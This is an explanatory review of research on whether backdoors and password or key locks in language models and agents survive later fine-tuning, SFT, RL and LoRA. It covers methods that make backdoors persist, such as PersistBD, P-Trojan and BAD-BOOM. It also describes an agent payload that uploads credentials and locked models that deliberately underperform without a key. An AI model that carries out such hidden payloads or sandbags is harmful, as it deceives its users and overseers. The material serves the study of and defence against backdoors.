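# How well backdoor triggers and secret-key capability locks survive further fine-tuning

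## What triggers, backdoors and locks are, and how their survival is measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a trained link between an input pattern, called the trigger, and a behaviour, called the payload, that is hidden from the model's users. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic or a patch of an image. Without it, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A model's owner can also use this construction to protect certain capabilities with a lock. The trigger is then a secret key, and the model shows those capabilities only when the input contains the key.

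Most models are trained further after their initial training, either by companies that download them and adapt them to their own tasks or by owners who update them. Each round of training changes the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The link between trigger and payload is stored in those weights too, so further training may erase it.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. When a user suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, unless the question begins with those two words, in which case it agrees on Quito. Guessing the phrase is practically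 impossible, because the model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and a trigger can be several tokens long.

### Two policies in one set of weights

The idea comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts with a thought experiment involving two networks. One classifies the image normally, and the other only detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the attacker's answer if the trigger is present and the first network's answer otherwise. An attacker who trains a model for a customer cannot use this design because the customer specifies the architecture, so a single ordinary network has to learn the same behavior. Gu and colleagues achieved this by changing only the training data. They copied a share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and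 trained the network on the originals and copies together.

On handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright mark in the corner of the image, and the payload was to label the image as the next digit up. The network gave this wrong label to more than 99% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. In a second experiment, a street-sign detector classified stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time.

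What such training produces is best pictured as two policies, a policy being a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write it as a function with two cases:

f(x) = U(x) if the trigger is in x; f(x) = f₀(x) otherwise.

Here f₀ is the ordinary model and U is the triggered behaviour. Training minimises the error on ordinary examples plus a weighted error on triggered examples. Without the ordinary examples, nothing in the data would penalise a model that always produced the payload. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train on 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same software task, but only one contains the trigger, so the model can fit both answers only by making its output depend on the trigger.

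Installing a backdoor does not take much data. Li and colleagues used 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples, and on two of their four models 10 to 20 triggered examples were nearly enough. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, a larger share of triggered images made the backdoor more reliable but the network slightly worse on clean images.

Backdoors soon spread beyond pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists later attacks on speech recognition, text classifiers and malware detectors. It notes that text was harder to attack because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by an invisible amount. Attackers of language models turned to rare words as triggers, then to sentence structure and writing style. Payloads also expanded from wrong labels to whole behaviours. For example, the Sleeper Agents models of Hubinger and colleagues (2024) write vulnerable code when the trigger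 is present. In agents, which are language models that use tools and act on a user's behalf, the payload can be an action. Zhan and colleagues hid a trigger in a code comment, and when their software agent read it, the agent issued a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server.

### A lock is the same device with the roles changed

A backdoored model behaves well by default but badly when it receives a rare input, called a trigger. A locked model shows its full capability only when it receives a rare, secret input, called a key, and otherwise refuses or answers weakly. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), the key is a password, and the models imitate a much weaker model until it appears. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a "SUDO key" explicitly designed as a backdoor trigger that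 gives access to protected knowledge. Other papers call the key a wake word.

Someone installing a backdoor usually has to teach the model the payload, whereas someone building a lock tends to start with a model that already has the capability and train it to give worse answers across the whole range of inputs that lack the key. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt brings out such answers. A reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the skill, so it can ask for a professional translation but cannot include a French–English dictionary. A locked model possesses the capability but does not exhibit it without the key.

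### What further training can consist of

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token in the response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For the software agents of Zhan and colleagues, a code change that resolved the issue earned one point, an unsuccessful change earned part of a point for resembling the known solution, and no change earned nothing. The difference between SFT and RL matters for hidden behaviours because SFT can push a model towards text it would hardly ever have written, whereas RL can reward only what the model already produces at least occasionally.

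Either method can train many or few parameters. Full-weight fine-tuning may change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Each weight matrix W₀ that it adapts becomes W₀ + BA, where only B and A are trained. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model.

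LoRA training never changes the original weights W₀, so it cannot delete a backdoor they contain. The added matrices can only counteract the backdoor, and anyone who subtracts them recovers the original model with the backdoor intact.

The purpose of the training matters as much as the method. Untargeted training doesn't include the trigger or aim at the payload. Examples are a bank adapting a downloaded model to its customer letters, and a defender fine-tuning on clean text in the hope of removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Targeted removal aims at the trigger, an estimate of it, or its effect inside the model. NIST describes one family of defences that first reconstruct the trigger by using an optimiser to search for the pattern that most reliably makes the model misclassify. They then use that pattern in place of the real trigger.

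### Three situations in which survival matters

Developers commonly fine-tune models trained by others, and may not know that a model carries a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of this workflow, though not of an attack. The coding company Cursor built it from another company's Kimi K2.5 through more pretraining, a short SFT phase and large-scale RL. In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a simple version of this process by retraining their backdoored detector of American street signs on clean images of Swedish ones. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without a backdoor that was retrained the same way, so part of the backdoor survived. The test was mild, however, because the retraining replaced only the last three layers,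 and the neurons that respond to the trigger were in earlier ones.

An outsider without the key may try to open a lock by fine-tuning the model, using either the weights or an account with a service that fine-tunes it on customers' data. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with SFT on good answers or with RL, and never included the password in the data. They had in mind an auditor who wants to find out what a model can do, but a thief would use the same methods.

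An owner may update a locked model to teach it new facts or correct its faults, and wants the lock to stay unchanged. Because the owner knows the key, they can put keyed examples into the new training data. The developer and the outsider can't do this, because the developer doesn't know that a trigger exists, and the outsider knows that there is a key but not what it is.

### Measuring what is left

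Two rates describe a backdoor before and after training. Zhan and colleagues define both as expected values over test inputs, which in practice are simple shares:

Attack success rate = triggered test inputs on which the payload appears ÷ all triggered test inputs

False trigger rate = test inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears ÷ all test inputs without the trigger

A working, well-hidden backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero. Test sets are often small, so a slight change in either rate may be sampling noise. Zhan and colleagues use 100 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones per setting. With 100 inputs, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of four percentage points, and observing no false triggers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

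It also helps to test the trigger on a model without a backdoor, because the trigger itself can lower accuracy. In one of the street-sign experiments, the yellow sticker lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps because it covered part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor explains nearly all of that drop. With a weaker backdoor, a reader could mistake the sticker's eight-point effect for the backdoor's.

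For a lock, the corresponding measures are keyed performance (how well the model does the protected task with the key) and unkeyed performance (how well it does the task without the key). Neither has a natural zero or maximum. Without the key, a model that refuses scores nothing, but one that guesses on four-way multiple-choice questions scores 25%. Keyed performance is compared with that of the model before it was locked. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025), a small Llama model with its key solved 67% of a tiny set of maths problems, against 94% for the unmodified model. Even before any later training, the access-control trigger that Li and colleagues trained into Google's Gemma-2-9B worked on only 82% of keyed inputs, so a score of 80% after an update would hardly count as damage.

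A lock fails if the key stops working or if the capability appears without the key. The following table uses invented numbers for a model with a lock on advanced mathematics, before any update and after each of three different updates.

| Invented example | Keyed performance | Unkeyed performance | Unrelated general test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 10% | 70% | The lock works |
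| After update A | 15% | 10% | 70% | The key has stopped working |
| After update B | 80% | 75% | 70% | The capability appears without the key |
| After update C | 3% | 2% | 20% | The update has ruined the model |

After update A, the customer who paid for the key can no longer use the capability, while after update B anyone can use it without a key. The gap between keyed and unkeyed performance is five points in both cases, so the gap alone shows that the lock has failed but not which of these failures occurred.

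Update C shows the need to measure general ability as well. Its unkeyed performance is the lowest in the table, which on its own would suggest that the lock is at its strongest. Measurements of backdoor removal can mislead in the same way. A model that produces only gibberish has an attack success rate of zero because it never produces the payload. A removal method deserves credit only if the model can still do its ordinary work afterwards.

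Attackers also need to preserve accuracy on normal inputs because, as Khilar remarks, a backdoor that wrecks it would be noticed by the owner and so would not be a useful attack. Researchers therefore also run tests unrelated to the trigger. Liu and colleagues checked their locked models on general-knowledge and conversation benchmarks, and Zhan and colleagues counted how many of the 300 software tasks in SWE-bench Lite their agents could resolve. The largest model Zhan and colleagues tested resolved 33.7% of the tasks before they inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that attack success rates alone would not have shown. Even if the backdoor survived later training, a developer who knew how well the original model performed would have had good reason to reject the weakened one.

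## Why training without the trigger weakens a backdoor, and when it does not

Untargeted training never directly penalises the payload, but it still weakens many backdoors, sometimes until the trigger stops working. A two-parameter model can show how this happens.

### A model with one trigger weight

Consider a spam filter that computes a score for each message and turns it into the probability of letting the message through:

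score = b + w × t

P(let through) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The trigger feature t is 1 if the message contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The trigger weight w affects only messages that contain the trigger, while the shared term b affects all messages. For simplicity, every message is spam, so the filter should block them all. An attacker has set w to 6 and b to −3. Ordinary spam then gets through with probability 0.05, and spam with the trigger gets through with probability 0.95.

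The owner, unaware of this, trains the filter on more spam that lacks the trigger. Training moves each parameter against its gradient, the rate at which the model's error (the loss) rises as that parameter rises. In this model, the gradient for one message is p − y for b and (p − y) × t for w, where p is the predicted probability and y is the correct answer, here 0. Since t is 0 in every message, the gradient for w is zero, and w stays at 6 however long the training lasts. The gradient for b is positive, so training lowers b.

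| Shared term b | Trigger weight w | Ordinary spam gets through | Triggered spam gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6 | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| −5 | 6 | 0.007 | 0.73 |
| −7 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

In the bottom row, the filter blocks most triggered spam even though the trigger still adds 6 to the score. The trigger is still linked to the payload, so anything that raised the shared term again would bring the payload back.

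The weakening also slows down, because the gradient for b equals p, which falls from 0.047 at the start to 0.007 once b reaches −5. At a constant learning rate, getting from −5 to −7 takes about seven times as many steps as getting from −3 to −5. Clean examples that the model already handles well barely change the shared term, so they do little to weaken the backdoor.

Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, including weights whose gradient is zero. Over a long enough run, this would destroy the link itself by bringing w close to zero. In ordinary fine-tuning the effect is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.00005 and a common decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps would reduce w from 6 to about 5.99, so nearly all the weakening over a run of that length has to come through shared parameters.

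In a large language model, the closest thing to a single trigger weight is the embedding of a rare trigger word, the list of numbers that represents that word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, pointed out that an embedding gets almost no gradient if its word hardly ever appears in the fine-tuning data. But the layers that turn the embedding into a payload also process ordinary text, so clean training changes them.

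### The first-order rule

Clean training can strengthen a backdoor as well as weaken it. If the owner had trained the filter on wanted messages, which it should let through, the shared term would have risen and the trigger would have become more reliable.

The direction of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the payload on triggered inputs, and let G_bd be its gradient. Let G_cl be the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean step of size η changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηG_cl. For a small step, the change in a smooth function is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters, so

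L_bd(θ − ηG_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl).

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. A clean step reinforces the backdoor by lowering its loss if the sum is positive, and weakens it if the sum is negative. A parameter with no clean gradient, such as w, adds nothing to the sum. At the filter's starting values, the gradients for b are −0.047 for the backdoor and +0.047 for the clean data. Their product is about −0.0022, so a clean step raises the backdoor loss by about 0.0022η.

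Kurita and colleagues worked this out for pretrained language models that users download and fine-tune, and saw that an attacker could exploit it by penalising conflict between the two gradients before releasing the model. They tested the idea on a sentiment classifier, using rare strings such as "cf" as triggers for a positive label. When IMDb film reviews stood in for the user's unknown data, a trigger planted by ordinary poisoning flipped only 14.5% of negative reviews after fine-tuning, compared with 4.2% for an unpoisoned model. With the penalty, it flipped 99.8%. But when Yelp or Amazon reviews stood in for the user's data, ordinary poisoning was enough to flip 100%.

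Zhan and colleagues take two quantities from the rule. Backdoor strength is S = −log(L_bd + ε), where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Gradient compatibility is C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖, the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. A backdoor should last longer if its loss starts lower and clean training does not raise it.

A backdoor's attack success rate at release is a poor guide to its strength. Suppose the filter lets through any message whose probability exceeds one half, and compare trigger weights of 6 and 10. Both backdoors start with an attack success rate of 100%. Once clean training has lowered b to −7, the weaker trigger gives a probability of 0.27 and never works, while the stronger one gives 0.95 and always works. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports a real example, in which the success rate of a backdoor in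 Llama-3.1-8B fell from 96.2% to 0.0% after renewed safety training when the researchers left out the part of their method meant to make the backdoor last.

The rule describes one small step, and gradients change as the parameters move. If the filter's initial slope held from b = −3 to b = −7, the trigger would still work with probability 0.79, but the true figure is 0.27. A strong backdoor has a very small gradient, which grows as the backdoor weakens, so the damage starts slowly and then speeds up. Common optimisers also rescale each parameter's gradient, and with enough rescaling the raw inner product can have the wrong sign.

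### When forgetting is certain

For one class of models, enough clean training is sure to remove a backdoor. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved this for losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. Training on the original clean data then ends at the same point wherever it begins, so the poisoned start eventually stops mattering. Getting within a distance ε of that point takes

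α γ_p / (ε [α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b])

steps, where α is the share of poisoned examples in the original training, σ_b and σ_p are lower limits on the curvature of the clean and backdoor losses, and γ_p is an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss. The number rises with α, because heavier poisoning starts the model farther from the clean optimum.

The theorem does not apply to the spam filter, because the filter's clean loss is flat in the direction of w and so is not strongly convex. A trigger weight of 6 fits the clean data as well as a weight of 0. Adding a penalty on large weights would make the loss curve in that direction too, so the theorem would apply and w would shrink towards zero. A neural network's loss has no single lowest point, so the theorem gives at most a hint of how further training would affect a backdoor in one.

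Li, Bhagoji and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on image classifiers that an owner keeps updating. They poisoned a tenth of one batch of training images, then fine-tuned on clean images that drifted from one update to the next, for instance by rotating handwritten digits a further four degrees each time. Attack success fell over successive updates for all three kinds of trigger they tried, and it fell faster when the images drifted more. This is what one would expect from the filter, because a model has more to learn from unfamiliar data. Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those added in a later update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones.

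Contrary to the theory, raising the share of poisoned images made a backdoor last longer only up to a point, after which adding more made it disappear sooner. The researchers did not explain this.

### Software agents after SFT and RL

Image classifiers differ greatly from the models that companies now download and adapt. Zhan and colleagues tracked their credential-stealing backdoor through a developer's whole training process in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. This process consisted of 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 records of solved software tasks, then 150 steps of RL on other tasks. None of the SFT records came from a task that the attacker had used. They tested an ordinary backdoor and a version that they had refined before release to make it last, using a method they call PersistBD.

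| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after SFT | Ordinary backdoor, after RL | Refined backdoor, after SFT | Refined backdoor, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% before the developer's training. SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL changed almost nothing. RL may have had little effect partly because it was short and its learning rate was at most a hundredth of SFT's. The false trigger rate stayed at zero throughout RL, so a developer who ran the finished agent on ordinary tasks would not have noticed the remaining backdoor. Its remaining success rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker who can leave the same comment in many code repositories.

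In a second test, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, attack success rose during RL from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model and from 34% to 42% for the refined backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. The test used 100 inputs, so either rise could be noise, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether such increases would recur.

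More SFT lowered the rate substantially only when the data was new. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 further updates left it at 16%. From nearly the same starting point, 3,100 updates on 4,871 unused records lowered it to 2%. This seems similar to the spam filter, where examples the model has already learned have little effect. However, the new records were also different in kind, because they showed failed attempts at tasks, and that run was longer than the 800-update one.

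The exact percentages in the table are less certain than they look. On an earlier division of the data, the ordinary backdoor's success rate after SFT was 40% instead of 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 49% instead of 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The training procedure was the same, and the attacker's backdoor data shared only two complete records with the developer's data. If a change of data can raise survival sixfold in the smallest model and reverse the order of the two models, the table is weak evidence on whether backdoors last longer in larger models.

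### Strength and compatibility under test

To test their two factors, strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model with different levels of each and gave them all the same clean SFT. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of nearly equal strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The evidence for strength is clearer. Changing one factor also shifted the other slightly, so the experiment does not fully separate them.

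The refinement applies both lessons. Before release, the attacker trains the model further to strengthen the backdoor and stop benign training from working against it. The attacker uses their own benign tasks for this because they cannot see the developer's. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the refinement raised strength from 10.9 to 14.3, which is roughly a thirtyfold fall in backdoor loss if the logarithm is natural, and moved compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016. As the table shows, the attack success rate after SFT was 74% with the refinement and 20% without it. Both versions resolved 9.0% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks after RL, so task performance did not reveal the refinement.

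Two unsuccessful variants of the refinement produced the payload on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger, and clean SFT erased both backdoors within its first pass through the data. In terms of the spam filter example, these backdoors had moved from the trigger weight into the shared term, where every clean example corrects them. The result suggests that a backdoor lasts partly because it does not activate on ordinary inputs, although both variants also had negative compatibility, which may have contributed to their erasure.

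Strength and compatibility don't predict how well a backdoor survives across models. After refinement, the 30-billion-parameter model had the highest strength (16.1) and compatibility (+0.024) of the three, yet its backdoor kept only half the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model's. A developer would also need to know the trigger to compute either measurement.

Developers can test their training more rigorously by planting backdoors designed to last. Suppose a company plants an ordinary backdoor in a copy of its model, runs its usual training and finds that attack success has fallen to 20%. With a backdoor designed to last, attack success would still have been 76% after the same training. The test with the ordinary backdoor measures protection only against careless attackers.

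### The claim of over 99% persistence

An attacker can also look for a trigger whose gradient already suits the clean task, instead of adjusting the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, P-Trojan, and reports that it "achieves over 99% persistence", where persistence is attack success after later training divided by attack success at release.

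They installed the backdoor in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model labels positive or negative. The payload was a refusal to answer. They then trained the models on clean data in two rounds, first on SST-2 again, as a developer might to clean up a suspect model, and then on programming exercises and school mathematics problems. The attack success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were as follows.

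| Method | At release | After clean SST-2 | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The baselines support part of the claim. The rare-token backdoor worked less than half the time to begin with, so its collapse may reflect low initial strength instead of badly aligned gradients. The trigger optimised for success at release is a fairer comparison because it also started at 100%, and it fell to 17%. This comparison is still imperfect, since two backdoors with the same success rate can differ in strength. A backdoor can also have a high persistence ratio and still work poorly. The edited model ended with a persistence of 98%, almost as high as P-Trojan's, though its backdoor worked only about half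 the time.

A bigger problem is that the second round of training mixed clean SST-2 examples in with the new tasks. Developers use such replay to keep a model from losing earlier skills, but Cui and colleagues had matched the trigger to SST-2, so each replayed example could help preserve the backdoor. Without replay, attack success in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67% and SST-2 accuracy to 81%. Freezing part of the model kept attack success at 100%, but the model then passed only 9.8% of the programming exercises. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the later tasks, so 67% is the more relevant figure for their scenario.

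The main comparison also gives no attack success rate for a model without a backdoor. An optimised string might make even that model more likely to refuse, so this control is needed to tell how much of the 100% is due to the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues tried P-Trojan on their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, using the same data split as before. After SFT, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for their ordinary trigger and 80% for the refined model. With only 100 test inputs, the 12-point gain over the ordinary trigger is weak evidence that P-Trojan helped. Combining P-Trojan with the refined model gave 100%. The claim of over 99% therefore holds for small models whose developer keeps training on the attacker's task, and there is no good reason to expect it elsewhere. Replay can preserve a backdoor along with the skill it is meant to protect, so developers need to test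 for backdoors after the last round of replay.

Cui and colleagues offer a proof as well, and it has a similar limit. They bound the backdoor loss after fine-tuning by

L_bd(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ,

where Δ is the distance that the weights have moved, φ is the angle between the two gradients, and β, υ and G are positive constants. They conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients the loss cannot rise. That follows only while Δ is smaller than 2υG/β, because the harmful term grows with the square of the distance and the helpful one only in proportion to it. Beyond that distance, the bound permits the backdoor to fade however good the alignment was.

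### Narrow and broad basins

How far the weights can move before a backdoor fails depends on the shape of its loss around the released weights. Near a minimum of that loss, the gradient is close to zero, so the loss changes mainly through curvature. Moving the weights a distance d in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hd². With d = 0.1, a curvature of 100 adds 0.5 to the loss, which cuts the probability of the payload from nearly 1 to about 0.6, while a curvature of 1 adds 0.005, which makes no practical difference.

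Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, moved the weights of backdoored models in two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor loss at each point. They found that conventional poisoning tends to leave a model in a narrow basin, a region of low loss with steep sides. Modest weight changes during SFT then move the model out of the basin, and the backdoor stops working.

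Their attack, BAD-BOOM, searches for weights where the backdoor loss is low both there and at all nearby weights. An existing technique does this by smoothing the loss equally for all parameters. Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor depends on a small, sensitive subset of parameters, so they apply more smoothing to those. They tested the attack on three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The triggers included a fixed sentence, the word "DEPLOYMENT" and the topic of Joe Biden, and the payloads were an insult and a refusal. Attack success stayed high after clean fine-tuning on sentiment, mathematics or general instructions.

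The basin picture is based on two directions in a space of about a billion dimensions, and other directions could look different. Broadening the basin makes the backdoor last longer, which is better evidence because it tests the explanation by changing the supposed cause. But the smoothing may also have made the backdoor stronger, meaning that its initial loss was lower.

Ordinary abilities seem to occupy much broader basins than poorly made backdoors do. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* describes regions within which random changes to the weights leave performance almost the same, and these regions grow with the size of the model. This difference in breadth would explain how one round of fine-tuning can remove a backdoor and leave the model's other abilities intact. The same work found that even for ordinary abilities, the loss rises sharply in the worst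 directions, so the effect of fine-tuning depends on which way the weights move as well as how far. Erasing a conventional backdoor with a little fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that the same defence would remove a backdoor whose maker has deliberately broadened its basin.

### Why LoRA on clean data removes backdoors poorly

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, whose added matrices are rarely strong enough to override a backdoor in the original weights. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned three kinds of language model with labelled text, using either the rare string "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples for one of three classification tasks. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six combinations of model and trigger.

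| Clean task | After full-weight fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 9–78% | 87–100% |
| CR (sentiment of customer reviews) | 20–100% | 84–100% |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 98–100% | 100% |

Luong and Chen attribute the problem to the size and direction of LoRA's update, whereas the usual explanation is that LoRA's added matrices have too low a rank to express the necessary change. They analyze the model as a single linear classifier with weights W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. The size of a matrix here is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. σ_pre is the size of W₀, and σ_Δ is the size of BA.

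On a triggered input, the old weights give the attacker's label a lead over the correct one. In suitable units this lead is ρ_bd σ_pre, where ρ_bd is a number between 0 and 1. The LoRA update favours the correct label by at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ, where ρ_cl measures how strongly the update supports correct labels on clean inputs and ρ_tr measures how much of that support the trigger can cancel. The correct label wins once s is larger than

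s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × [σ_pre / σ_Δ].

For example, with ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.3, ρ_tr = 0.1 and old weights 20 times the size of the update, s has to exceed 50, while a common setting is 2. The formula holds only if ρ_bd is the actual size of the attacker's lead. Luong and Chen assume only that the lead is at least ρ_bd, which isn't quite enough for their proof, because a larger lead would need a larger s.

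Their measurements agree with this account. In the BERT and RoBERTa models, the updates were far smaller than the original weights in every layer, and their main directions still overlapped slightly with those of the original weights, which may include the directions that respond to the trigger. When they multiplied a finished LoRA update for a LLaMA model by increasingly large factors, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. A multiplier of 128 also reduced accuracy on clean inputs, so enlarging a badly aligned update is not a good way to remove the backdoor.

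One reason for the small updates is that a poisoned model may already do the new task well. A BERT model that the researchers had poisoned using film reviews labelled 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, which left little for LoRA to improve. This cannot be the full explanation, because the LLaMA model started at 51% on SST-2, no better than guessing, and LoRA raised it to about 95% while the trigger still worked every time.

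Training that can change every weight may still fail to remove a backdoor, as the CoLA results show. The backdoored models in that test had learned the trigger from film reviews labelled by sentiment, whereas the CoLA task is to judge grammar. By the first-order rule, training on an unrelated task could leave a backdoor intact because the new task's gradient is nearly orthogonal to the backdoor's, though Luong and Chen did not measure this. The CoLA results qualify the finding that image classifiers forget faster when their data drift more. New data weaken a backdoor only if they change the parameters it depends on, and data that differ from the old data may leave those parameters largely unchanged.

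Luong and Chen also modified LoRA so that its updates are larger, reflect the clean task more strongly and avoid the main directions of the original weights. On SST-2, this reduced attack success to between 2% and 17% with little loss of accuracy. On CoLA, attack success was still 60% and 75% in two cases with the sentence trigger. With standard LoRA, the fine-tuned models scored between 92% and 96% on clean SST-2 reviews while their triggers still worked at least 87% of the time, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoors. All these tests used moderate-sized classifiers, and the modified method has not been tested on a large agent with a backdoor.

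## How much clean data removal takes

Papers on backdoor removal often report the amount of fine-tuning needed as a single number, such as 5% of the training data or 3,000 updates. Repeating the result requires knowing how many distinct clean examples the training used, how many steps it ran, the learning rate, and whether the examples contained the trigger.

Simple bookkeeping connects the first two:

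steps × batch size = distinct examples × passes through the data

The batch size is the number of examples that the model processes in one step. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives the number of examples shown to the model, including repeats. With 2,500 examples and a batch size of 50, a developer can run 50 steps, which is one pass through the data, or 50,000 steps, which is 1,000 passes.

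### Why one number says little

To first order, a clean step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about −η(G_bd · G_cl). The total change over a run is roughly the sum of these terms, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves it about the same if the steps are small. The total also depends on the number of distinct examples, because G_cl shrinks once the model has fitted its data, and on the trigger, which determines how directly G_cl opposes G_bd.

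The spam filter from the previous section shows how large the last effect can be. It starts with a shared term of −3 and a trigger weight of 6, and it lets through any message whose probability exceeds one half. Suppose the owner trains it on correctly labelled spam, one message per step, until it blocks triggered spam.

| Learning rate | Training on spam without the trigger | Training on spam with the trigger |
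|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 385 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | about 3,860 steps | 20 steps |

Triggered spam produces a gradient 20 times as large as ordinary spam's, and it changes the trigger weight as well as the shared term. Removal succeeds in all four cells, but the longest run takes almost 2,000 times as many steps as the shortest. Even with triggered examples, the trigger weight is still above 4 when the payload stops, so much of the link survives. This filter can't be used to test the effect of distinct examples, because all its messages look alike.

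Training on triggered examples also works well on large models. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an agent built on Qwen3-8B, then trained it on inputs that contained the trigger but had harmless responses. This removed the payload in 37 of 40 runs and left an attack success rate of 1–2% in the other three. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make such examples, and most published estimates of how much clean data is needed are for that defender.

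### Budgets for image classifiers

One early defence needed clean images but no training. Gu and colleagues had noticed that their trigger activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean images, which suggested that a defender could delete those neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean validation inputs through a backdoored network and recorded each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer. They then deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

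Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. The traffic-sign figures measure the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys, because that attack aimed for any wrong answer instead of a particular one. In all three networks, the backdoor failed only after the defender had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, and a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell when that point has been reached.

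An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Liu and colleagues built this attack and found that it evaded pruning. To counter it, they pruned the network and then fine-tuned it on clean data, which in some cases cut attack success to 0% with a 0.4% drop in accuracy. Pruning can delete neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, which fine-tuning can't change because, like the filter's trigger weight, they get no gradient from those inputs. Fine-tuning can then change a backdoor in the active neurons that pruning leaves behind.

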